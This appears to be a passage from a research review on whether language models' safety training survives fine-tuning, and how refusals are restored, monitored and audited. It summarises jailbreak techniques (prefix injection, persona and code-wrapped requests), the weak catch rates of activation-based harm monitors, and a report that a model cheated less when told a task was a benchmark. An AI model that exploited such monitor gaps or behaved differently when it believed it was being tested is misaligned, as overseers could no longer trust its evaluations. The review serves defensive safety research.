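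Measurements inside the model also suggest that its recovery was incomplete. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, few of them active at once. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to speech by morally dubious characters, and strengthening it made an aligned model misbehave. After the misaligned model was retrained on correct health advice, its misalignment score was almost zero, but the feature's activation had fallen only part of the way to its original level. This model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

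The feature is itself a marker, so its level should be interpreted cautiously. In another experiment it rose when only 5% of the training data were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A raised level might reflect a hidden tendency to misbehave or a harmless trace of the data. Behaviour on a wider set of questions is better evidence that something remained. During retraining on secure code, all the types of bad behaviour became less common, but some took far longer to fall than the main score and were still above their original levels after 180 updates.

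*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar changes in four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreaking, and weakened those for refusal and the model's identity as an assistant. This suggests that the training reduced refusal without deleting it, though it doesn't show where the refusal features came from.

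### When realignment is slower than it looks

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery. They misaligned Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice, then realigned it with 40 examples of sound advice. The model stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again, as though the correction had immunised it.

However, the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. The model had probably learned to write long answers, with better advice as part of that style. The experiment covered only one model and eight test questions, but the same problem could affect refusal experiments, where refusals are usually short and similar.

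It is also unclear which data can realign a model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested 12 kinds of realignment data on 12 kinds of misalignment in three models. Misalignment was low after most of this retraining, whether or not the new data matched the original problem. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a more selective effect. Misalignment training had damaged models' ability to recognise their own writing in every case, and training them in that skill reduced misalignment in every case. Training on a different skill reduced misalignment only where that skill had been damaged. Examples of good advice may work on almost any kind of misalignment because they show the wanted behaviour directly, while practice at an unrelated skill helps only if it undoes part of the damage.

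Recovery can also fail. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) alternated between misaligning and realigning models for five rounds. With one widely used preference dataset, the first realignment of Llama 3.1 lowered its unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63. In later rounds the score stayed close to 0.77 whether the model was being misaligned or realigned. With a different dataset, realignment worked well at first but less well with each round.

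Recovery became harder over repeated rounds of safety training, though it should have become easier if every round left a useful trace. This seems to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, but the methods differ, and repeated training may gradually make a model less able to change, which could cancel any benefit from earlier rounds. A developer who plans to restore safety after each of many updates shouldn't assume that the tenth repair will be as easy as the first.

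### Repair without any safety data

If refusals return when nobody has shown the model any, quick learning can't be the explanation. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repair a fine-tuned model by arithmetic on its weights. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones:

Δ = W_fine-tuned − W_original

The method then splits each matrix of changes into simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. A few strong patterns should contain what the model learned about its new task, while the many weak ones should be mostly noise from training. The method deletes every pattern below a threshold and adds the rest back to the original weights. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median strength. The method needs no examples or further training.

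The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused. Winogrande contains pronoun puzzles, WikiQA contains factual questions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

| Model and fine-tuning task | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Winogrande | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WikiQA | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MedQA | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% |
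| Qwen3.5-4B, Winogrande | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, WikiQA | 97.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MedQA | 95.0% | 99.5% | 91.5% |

Where fine-tuning had reduced refusals, the repair reversed between 59% and 100% of the drop. It also reduced excessive refusals in Qwen. After training on WikiQA, Qwen's refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded alarming had risen from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair lowered it to 4.0%.

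The repair failed on the Qwen model trained for medical questions, which ended up refusing less often than either the original or the fine-tuned version, and its answers scored as slightly more harmful on another benchmark. Abro and Tahir expect the method to fail when the useful changes are spread thinly over many weak patterns, because it would delete them as noise. The largest loss in the table is 15 percentage points, so the results don't show whether the method could reverse a collapse like the one in Guo and colleagues' models.

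The method puts much of the original model back, so the repaired refusals are not evidence of memory in the fine-tuned model. The activation transplants described earlier are similar in this respect. The method does show that the model could keep nearly all of what it had learned about its new task without the changes that weakened refusal. This helps only developers who still have the original weights.

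### Three explanations of a fast recovery

Retraining on ten examples might restore refusal because some effect of the earlier safety training remained, because any model can easily learn to refuse, or because the examples bring back a tendency to start answers in a certain way.

Refusal should be easy to learn, because pretrained models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones quite well, as the probes showed, and most refusals use a few stock phrases. Retraining then only needs to attach a familiar phrase to a distinction the model already makes. This would explain why even models with exam scores near chance recovered. If so, a never-trained control would also need few examples, but no one seems to have checked. Ji and colleagues never used fewer than 1,000 safe examples, so their experiments can't show whether ten would have been enough.

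Guo and colleagues lean partly towards the habit explanation, describing safety as partly a "shallow, output-level mechanism". Habit and retained learning are compatible, since the habit may be what safety training left behind. S would then be well above zero, but the saving would have limited value. The model would quickly resume saying "I'm sorry" to requests like the ten it had just seen, but might still answer a harmful request of another kind.

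Longer safety training leads to faster relearning, which is the best evidence for retained learning because ease of learning alone would not produce that pattern. It shows that something survives, at least after harmful fine-tuning of small models. Nobody has shown how much survives after harmless fine-tuning, or whether what survives is more than a preference for certain words. Until someone runs the control, ease of learning and habit seem enough to explain the ten-example result.

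The same experiment could test whether the damaged model recovers quickly only because it kept a habit of repeating a stock refusal phrase. Researchers could retrain both models on refusals in unfamiliar wording, covering only some categories of harm, and then test them on the other categories. If the damaged model also needed fewer examples than the control to refuse requests in those other categories, and still answered harmless requests, its safety training would have left more than that habit.

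## Whether surviving safety knowledge can act when a harmful request arrives

Retraining on ten examples may restore a damaged model's refusals, but somebody has to notice the problem first. A deployed model's weights normally don't change when it answers harmful requests, so the requests themselves don't start this recovery. In the nurse, the hepatitis B virus's own surface protein activates the memory cells, without anyone having to detect the infection.

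The activations and the text do change during an answer, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A surviving ability to refuse can help at that moment only if something in the request, the answer so far or the software around the model triggers it.

### Starting the answer with a refusal

Guo and colleagues tested a simple trigger on the two Llama models with extra safety training, after the 100 harmless examples had damaged them. Without changing any weights, they made every answer begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" and let the model write the rest. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000.

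The damaged weights could therefore still produce refusals. Guo and colleagues argue that the phrase adds no safety knowledge, so the knowledge must have survived. But finishing a refusal may not take much knowledge, because "I'm sorry" often leads to one in ordinary text. Guo and colleagues don't report starting answers to harmless requests with the same phrase, which would show whether the model was still responding to harm or only completing a familiar sentence. They also don't report trying the phrase on a model that had only been pretrained, which would show how much of the effect came from safety training.

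The difference between the two models is better evidence that safety training left something usable. Both received the same harmless fine-tuning and the same phrase, but the phrase prevented 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the model with more safety training, compared with 59% in the other. The first model was also less damaged to begin with, which may explain part of the gap.

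Without help, these models rarely start with a refusal, because a compliant first word is now more likely than a refusing one. Once an answer has opened with "Sure", the model will most likely keep complying. The phrase overrides that first choice, and the rest of the answer follows from it.

After harmful fine-tuning, an answer that opens with a refusal is much less likely to stay a refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* sorted 110 harmful requests by how likely a damaged code-writing model was to open with a refusal. For 22 of the 32 requests where that probability was above 0.9, the answer began as a refusal and then turned harmful. The same happened for 52 of the 68 requests where it was between 0.6 and 0.9. The damage to this model went beyond the first few words, so starting its answers with a refusal would probably achieve little.

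### Switching to refusal partway through

A model that has begun a harmful answer might still stop. Ordinary safety training mostly shows models refusals that start at the first word, so they get little practice at stopping partway through. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* describes an earlier method, Decoupled Refusal Training, that trains models to switch to refusal at different points in an answer.

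*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gets a similar effect without retraining. The chat template ends with a header that opens the model's answer. Inserting that header again partway through a harmful answer made the model start refusing, even when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals) had produced the answer. As the answer grew longer, activations at the inserted header also separated harmful from harmless answers better, while those at the last ordinary word did not.

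This resembles immune recall more than retraining does, because it works within one answer and uses what the model already has. But the serving software has to insert the header, either on a schedule or in response to some other signal.

### Latent Guard

An operator who started every answer with "I'm sorry" would have a useless product, so something has to decide when to intervene. Zhao and colleagues proposed using the harmfulness signal that survives fine-tuning. Their monitor, Latent Guard, reads the activations h at the last token of the user's instruction and calculates

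score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

where each μ is the average activation for a set of example prompts, and cos measures how closely two directions match. A score of zero or more means that the request looks harmful, and the operator can then block it.

Persuasion prompts wrap a harmful request in an argument for answering it. Among those that got past a Qwen2 model's refusals, Latent Guard correctly classified 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. This seems to show that a model's own activations can be used to detect harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

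Latent Guard performed much worse in a larger test. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) rebuilt it for 15 models and tested it on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts included slang, persuasion and jailbreak wrappers, and many of the harmless ones used alarming words or the same wrappers. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. Latent Guard then caught 23% of the harmful prompts, while the models themselves refused 32% and Llama Guard 3 caught about 40%.

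The two results conflict less than they appear to. The 75% figure is the share of harmful prompts caught among those the model had failed to refuse, and it doesn't account for false alarms. Mishra and colleagues also ran Latent Guard at its published threshold on harmful and harmless requests in the same kind of jailbreak wrapper. The share of harmful prompts it missed and the share of harmless ones it flagged added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model. Random guessing would give 1.0, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.50.

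Monitoring the last token of the whole prompt raised the catch rate to 44%, but the signal there mostly reflects refusal, so the monitor would probably weaken along with the refusals it was meant to back up. The signal at the end of the instruction is more independent of refusal, but a classifier that only counted words ranked the prompts better in every model.

Mishra and colleagues tested models that still refused, so 32% was a fairly demanding comparison. In a model that had stopped refusing, a monitor that caught 23% would be an improvement. Latent Guard also adds almost no computation, because it uses activations that the model already produces. But a separate classifier is generally the better choice for an operator with the resources to run one, since fine-tuning the chat model can't damage it.

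### Linking recognition to refusal

A monitor can also switch refusal on inside the model instead of blocking the request. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) added the refusal direction to the model's activations only when a harm detector responded. The test used prefix injection, in which an attacker gets the answer to open with agreement, the reverse of Guo and colleagues' experiment. Attack success fell from 98.2% to 3.3% over 600 trials. Together, the detector and the added direction supply the missing trigger without changing the weights, but they protect only against requests that the detector catches.

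*HARC* instead tries to train the link into the model. The paper first measures the harmfulness and refusal readings under three types of jailbreak. Giving the model a rule-breaking persona lowered the refusal reading but left harmfulness high. Automatically rewriting the request did the reverse, and hiding the request in program code lowered both. As the model wrote its harmful answers to the first two types, both readings rose to the levels seen in other harmful answers. The paper argues that the prompt had already committed the model to complying by then, so the refusal signal "comes too late".

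For each harmful training prompt, HARC adds this penalty:

L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations match the harmfulness and refusal directions, each at its own token. The penalty is zero once both reach 0.5. A corresponding penalty pushes both down on harmless prompts, and similar terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer. HARC links the two values indirectly, by repeatedly training them to rise and fall together; the formula itself doesn't make either depend on the other.

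The paper scores attack success from 0 to 1, based on a judge's harm ratings, and averages it over four jailbreaks. After HARC training, the average fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in a Llama model and from 0.632 to 0.133 in a Qwen model. Both models also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded alarming. But HARC includes ordinary refusal training, which explains much of the gain. In a separate comparison over three attacks, Llama's score was 0.492 at first, 0.233 with refusal training and a term that protects harmless answers, and 0.120 with the full method. The link between the two readings therefore accounts for about 30% of that improvement.

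HARC helped least against requests hidden in code, where Llama's score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. The model barely detected harm in these requests, so the method had little to strengthen. Later training can also break the link, because it is stored in the weights. Training on about 160 harmful examples returned the Llama model to its original behaviour, and it took roughly as few to undo ordinary refusal training. HARC could make refusal more dependable before deployment, but it doesn't give a damaged model a way to repair itself.

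### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This might give surviving safety knowledge more time to act, since a model that would have opened with "Sure" could first write that the request is harmful. Guo and colleagues tested chat models that answer directly, so their results can't show whether reasoning would have helped.

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be turned on or off. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

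| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

Reasoning made every model less safe. Yan and colleagues found that long reasoning often focused on how to carry out the instruction rather than whether to do so.

The content of the reasoning matters too. After fine-tuning on school maths problems with worked solutions, eight models gave harmful answers about five percentage points more often on average. Training on the same questions with a simple copying task left the rate almost unchanged. In another experiment, the worked solutions were edited to remove habits such as looking for easy confirmation, and harmful answers fell in five of the eight models. They rose by 29 points in one of the others, Mixtral, so removing these habits is not a dependable fix.

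*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after harmless reasoning training, reason their way to complying with harmful requests, partly by coming to treat the requests as less harmful. A small amount of training in reasoning about safety largely prevented this. The ability to refuse was apparently still easy to recover, but reasoning alone did not restore it.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, a refusal probe gave high scores throughout the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Cutting the reasoning short made the models refuse more often. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and disabling the 3% of them that most suppressed refusal brought the attack success rate below 10%.

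The probe scores are weaker evidence than these interventions. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so a high score may mean only that the topic is harmful. The interventions changed what the models did, which suggests that the models could still refuse but that this ability was being suppressed.

There is also evidence that reasoning can help. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers from each chain. Answers agreed more within a chain than across chains, so the reasoning affected the outcome. One request, about identity theft, went to a small Llama model trained on another model's reasoning. The model complied almost every time when its reasoning began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity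 theft", and refused all 15 times when it began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". This resembles the refusal-phrase result, except that here the opening arose by chance.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that such turning points come early. A probe on the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would ultimately refuse or comply, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Turning reasoning on changed a model's usual response for at most 30% of prompts. It made three models more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse.

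GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, differs in that it was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, it also reached its decision more gradually over the chain of thought, whereas the small Llama model usually decided in the first few sentences. Reasoning therefore seems to help a model refuse mainly if the model was trained to use it that way. For some newer models, reasoning makes little difference. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning on and off, and their refusal rates changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

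Developers are trying two ways to train models to act on their safety knowledge. *AdvChain* (2025) trains models on examples in which the reasoning hesitates and then corrects itself, and reports fewer refusals of harmless requests than conventional safety training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains the model to decide about safety before it starts to reason. Deciding first seems to suit current models better because the outcome is usually settled early, but models trained this way still refused a noticeable share of harmless requests in some settings.

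### Whether the response comes in time

As with infections, the trigger and the response must both happen before the harm does. In a single answer, the harm can begin as soon as the user reads a useful instruction. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the first dangerous detail comes at token 100, two seconds in. A monitor that needs 32 tokens can stop the answer after about 0.6 seconds, before the detail appears. If the detail comes at token 20, the same monitor is too late unless the operator holds back the text until the check is complete. Holding back the text delays the harm, which a doctor can't do with an infection. Retraining the model is too slow in either case.

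An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, which leaves more time to check for harm. If the harmful purpose becomes detectable after step 4 and the damage happens at step 10, checks no more than six steps apart will always include one in between. A check immediately before any action that can't be undone is safer still, because nobody knows the two step numbers in advance.

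Three independent checks that each caught 23% of harmful cases would together catch 54% (1 − 0.77³). The real figure is probably lower, because a monitor that misses a disguised request once is likely to miss it again. More checks also produce more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 4.5% per check, an innocent task with 20 independent checks would have a 60% chance of at least one. The 4.5% rate comes from deliberately misleading prompts, so ordinary work should cause fewer false alarms.

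Agents also face requests whose purpose becomes clear only when several harmless-looking pieces are combined. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model on such requests. Both versions refused more often than the original model when the combined pieces revealed a harmful aim, but they also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%. Checking each step separately would miss this kind of harm, so the monitor has to check the whole task.

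Retraining on ten examples takes little time, but a developer who audits monthly may not discover the problem for 30 days. If a model's ASR rose to 75% just after an audit and it received 100 harmful requests a day, it would give about 2,250 harmful answers before the next audit. Retraining would protect only later users. An audit between fine-tuning and release avoids this delay because users don't yet have access to the damaged model.

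A model whose refusals return only after retraining is therefore more like a dialysis patient, who needs regular antibody checks and boosters, than like the nurse. It needs regular testing and retraining, even if it relearns quickly.

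## How to check a safety marker across many fine-tuned models

A developer who has to test and repair a model after every update needs a quick test that reliably predicts harm. The developer can't tell from one model whether the refusal rate does this, just as researchers can't tell from one nurse's blood result whether antibody levels predict protection. Vaccine researchers compare many people, and developers can similarly compare many fine-tuned models.

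### From a vaccine trial to a set of models

Researchers would fine-tune many copies of one safety-trained chat model on different kinds of harmless data. For each copy, they would record the marker, such as the refusal rate on a standard benchmark. They would then test every copy on a separate set of realistic requests that had not been used to choose the marker, and count the harmful answers. Prentice's condition holds if the type of fine-tuning no longer predicts harm once the marker is known.

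Suppose they fine-tune 20 copies on maths problems and 20 on customer-service conversations. Both groups refuse 80% of the benchmark's harmful requests on average. But on 300 held-out requests per model, the maths models give harmful answers to 5% and the customer-service models to 30%. The marker fails because the two groups have the same average refusal rate but very different rates of harmful answers. One possible reason is that the benchmark contains blunt one-line requests, while fine-tuning on customer-service conversations trained models to give in to users who persist.

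The regression from the vaccine trials needs an extra term here:

log-odds of a harmful answer = b₀ + b₁Z + b₂S + u

Z is the type of fine-tuning, S is the refusal rate, and u is a random difference between individual models. In the example, the odds of a harmful answer are about eight times as high in the customer-service group, so b₁ is about 2.1 instead of zero. Without u, the 12,000 answers would count as independent results, although they come from only 40 models.

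A marker that fails this test may still be useful within each group. Suppose the refusal rates ranged from 70% to 90% and the harmful answers were as follows.

| Fine-tuning data | Models refusing 70% | Models refusing 80% | Models refusing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8% harmful | 5% harmful | 2% harmful |
| Customer service | 40% harmful | 30% harmful | 20% harmful |

In both rows, models that refuse more are less harmful, but a customer-service model that refuses 90% of test requests is more dangerous than a maths model that refuses 70%. A developer could still use the refusal rate by setting a separate threshold for each type of fine-tuning.

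Models are easier to study this way than people are, because researchers can assign the fine-tuning data at random, start every copy from identical weights and give them all the same harmful requests. Researchers should also vary the length of training and the learning rate for each type of data, or they may mistake an effect of these settings for an effect of the data.

### Existing studies of many models

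The closest study so far is *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), which audited 14 small Llama and Qwen models, most of them fine-tuned versions that other people had published. It scored each model separately on harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, excessive refusal and general ability.

Two of the Llama models lost 1.9 and 2.0 points on the score for harmful requests. On the cyberattack score, the first became safer by 0.7 points and the second by 16.2. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer who knew only the harmful-request scores could not have known that the models differed this much on cyberattacks.

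The Llama group also included a pretrained model, which scored 17.5 points below the chat model on harmful requests. That gap roughly measures what the chat model's later training had added. The study's average loss of 4.9 points includes the pretrained model as one of eight fine-tuned versions. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, or about 18% of the gap.

Han and Takahashi compare each model with its original, but they do not test whether one score predicts another. Their held-out prompts come from the same benchmarks as the prompts they used to develop a repair, so results on the held-out prompts are not a separate, realistic outcome.

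SafeTune, a software library Seth and colleagues released in September 2026, applies the same refusal tests to every model. Of 16 fine-tuned models, 15 refused less than their originals, but the type of training data poorly predicted how much less. Training on program code lowered the average refusal rate by 64.5 percentage points in a small Llama model and by 0.3 points in a Qwen model of similar size.

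In one of their case studies, the general refusal rate did little to reveal a serious problem. They fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, repaired its weights, and then also steered it by adjusting its activations while it ran. The last column shows how often the assistant cited a protected trait such as sex or religion to justify a decision.

| Stage | Refused general harmful requests | Refused unfair-lending requests | Used a protected trait |
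|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0% | 95.8% |
| Repaired | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| Repaired and steered | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% |

The repaired model refused more general requests than the original, yet it used protected traits much more often. The lending percentages look like counts out of 24, so lending refusals may have fallen only from two to none, which could easily be chance. The rise in biased answers, from 16 to 23 out of 24, is harder to attribute to chance. Even the original model did badly here, so its safety training had apparently given little protection against unfair lending.

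The SafeTune comparisons include neither a control model that never had safety training nor a retraining test. Only the case studies use requests from the model's intended job.

Researchers could use risk scores for individual training examples to build a set of models with different amounts of damage. Wang and colleagues, whose work on Qwen3-8B's declining safety score appeared in May 2026, calculate how one training step on an example would change the weights. They compare that change with two directions, one towards a deliberately harmful version of the model and one towards a version with extra safety training:

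risk = Σ (u · v_danger − u · v_safety)

In this formula, u is the change in one block of weights and each v is a direction, all scaled to length 1. The sum runs over all the blocks.

They ranked harmless examples by risk and trained a separate model on each of five sets of 1,000. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) was 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%, from the riskiest set to the safest. The ASR fell at every step in 10 of 12 settings. Five results in random order would do so only once in 120 tries, so the risk scores predict the ASR well. But the ASR is also a marker, and they did not measure harm on separate realistic requests or test how quickly the damaged models relearned refusal.

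### One audit in order

Each model in such a comparison needs its own audit, and so does any model a developer is considering releasing. Some steps of the audit depend on earlier ones, so the order matters.

1. Test the original model with the same requests, settings and judge. If it rarely refuses, a later fall can't show much. Lee and colleagues excluded a Mistral model from their experiments because it refused only 16% to 18% of one set of harmful requests before any damage.
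2. Test a never-trained control that has had the same fine-tuning. Any reading that is just as good in the control is not evidence of surviving safety training.
3. Check that the answers are coherent, by reading a sample and measuring perplexity. If the model answers everything with one letter, change the format of the test before scoring its safety.
4. Score refusal and harmfulness separately, and have people relabel some answers to catch judge errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models generally complied with more requests than they gave harmful answers to, so some of the compliant answers were safe. Count refusals of harmless requests too.
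5. Recalibrate any probe on fresh harmless prompts, then check it on labelled harmful ones. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, accuracy after recalibration ranged from 45% to 97%. Calling every prompt harmful would have scored 67% on the same mixture.
6. Retrain copies of the fine-tuned model and the control on a few refusals, test them after every update, and calculate the savings score.
7. Measure harmful output on held-out requests, using the model exactly as users will meet it, including any filters.

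Only the last step measures something close to protection in use, and it is the hardest to prepare because realistic harmful requests are difficult to collect in large numbers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out clearly harmful prompts from a large collection. They checked 100 of its labels by hand and agreed with 78.

The table shows how to interpret the main combinations of results.

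| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Refusal has fallen, but harmfulness and held-out harm have not risen | The style of answer has changed and protection has held |
| Refusal has fallen and held-out harm has risen, but the model relearns much faster than the control | Protection is lost, although something from safety training survives |
| The same, but the model relearns no faster than the control | Protection is lost, with no evidence that anything survives |
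| The probe fails at its old threshold but works at a new one, and held-out harm is unchanged | The probe has drifted and any monitor built on it needs a new threshold |
| Refusal is unchanged, but held-out harm has risen | The marker has missed a loss of protection |
| Many answers are garbled or one letter long | No conclusion is possible until the model has a test it can answer |

A developer who measures only refusal can't tell the first three rows apart and would miss the fifth. This is a strong reason to do step 7 even when every earlier result looks good.

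### How many requests are enough

If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent requests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in 300 requests, its failure rate is probably below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. A rate of 1% may still be too high for a popular service, since 10,000 harmful requests a day would produce 100 harmful answers.

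The requests must be independent, and many test sets contain the same request in several wordings. Suppose the 300 are really 30 requests, each reworded ten times, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results for different wordings. The effective number is then

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

and the limit rises from 1% to about 5%.

The limit also applies only to requests drawn the same way as the test set. A clean result on 300 short English requests puts no limit on failures in long conversations or other languages. The lending assistant could have passed a large general test and still given biased reasons for refusing loans.

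Auditing many models also makes it more likely that at least one will get a perfect score by luck. If 40 models each had a true failure rate of 1%, about two of them would get through 300 requests without a failure. A developer who tries many versions and chooses one with a perfect score to release should therefore test it again on new requests.

Comparing two models can take more requests than checking one. The difference between 5% and 30% is obvious with 300 requests per model, but a tester would need about 1,050 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 8%.

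### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, whereas an antibody level doesn't depend on whether the patient knows what the blood test is for. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the previous version's rate barely changed. The experiment was small, and peralice calls it tentative. Anthropic's system card for a related model reports how often awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices. But cheema (2026) says in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little idea of how much behaviour changed or in which direction.

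These results concern cheating and general conduct in leading models, so they don't show that small fine-tuned models refuse more often when they recognise a test. A tester can check for this by sending the held-out requests with and without a line announcing a test. Monitoring the model in use is another safeguard. However, the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

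### Diagnosing or simply retraining

The full audit takes time, and if ten examples can restore refusal, a developer may prefer to retrain after every update without finding out what went wrong. Let D be the cost of diagnosis, R the cost of retraining including its side effects, and q the share of models that need it. Diagnosing first costs D + qR on average, while always retraining costs R. Diagnosis is cheaper only if

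D < (1 − q)R

Suppose diagnosing a model takes 40 hours and retraining it takes 2. Even if only one model in ten needs retraining, diagnosing first saves time only if it takes less than 1.8 hours per model. The nurse's doctor can reason the same way, since one more dose of vaccine may be simpler than a series of tests for remaining memory cells.

A developer who routinely retrains models doesn't need the never-trained control, the probe or the savings score to decide whether to release one. The developer still needs the baseline, the coherence check, the separate scores and the held-out outcome, because retraining may fail or cause new problems.

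Research on continual learning, which tries to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones, supports including the safety examples in fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues tested a method that keeps 250 examples from safety training, along with the model's original output scores for them, and penalises the model for moving away from those scores. After fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, the ASR was 0.5% with the method and 66.0% without it. Accuracy on the maths problems fell from 24.8% to 22.0%.

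When a tenth of the training data was harmful, the ASR was 2.3% with 250 safety examples and 3.5% with 50, compared with 76.7% without the method. The protected model also refused more harmless requests that sounded alarming, 14.4% compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model. Another method, which uses no safety examples and keeps the model's internal states close to their original values, had an ASR of 2.7% and refused only 3.0% of the harmless requests. But when a fifth of the data was harmful, its ASR rose to 55.6%.

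The choice of safety data matters as much as the method. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) fine-tuned four models on ordinary tasks and replaced a tenth of the training data with safety examples. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 6.3% of test requests when fine-tuned without safety examples. The rate fell to 0.6% with examples that Llama 3 had generated itself, after another model had flagged its unsafe answers for correction. It rose to 31.6% with BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, which also made two of the other three models more harmful. A developer who added BeaverTails as a precaution without testing the result could easily have released a more harmful model.

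Quick repairs to the weights are also unpredictable. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a clinical assistant, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A repair that took about four seconds raised the rate to 72.0%, recovering about half the loss. Another repair, applied at full strength, lowered the refusal rate to 13.5% and cut the model's score on medical questions from about 50% to 20.7%.

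A repair can also restore the marker without restoring protection, as the edit to the lending assistant's weights did. Retraining can do the same, especially if its examples resemble the test requests, because the model may learn to refuse those requests and little else. Developers should keep the held-out requests, and preferably some whole categories of harm, out of the retraining data. Comparisons of many models should treat repair as a separate type of fine-tuning, because a refusal rate of 95% may be less reassuring in a model that has just been retrained to refuse.

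Diagnosis is still worthwhile if repairs keep failing or if a developer wants to choose a less damaging kind of fine-tuning. It is also necessary when a monitor depends on a probe, because retraining the model can shift the probe's scores again.
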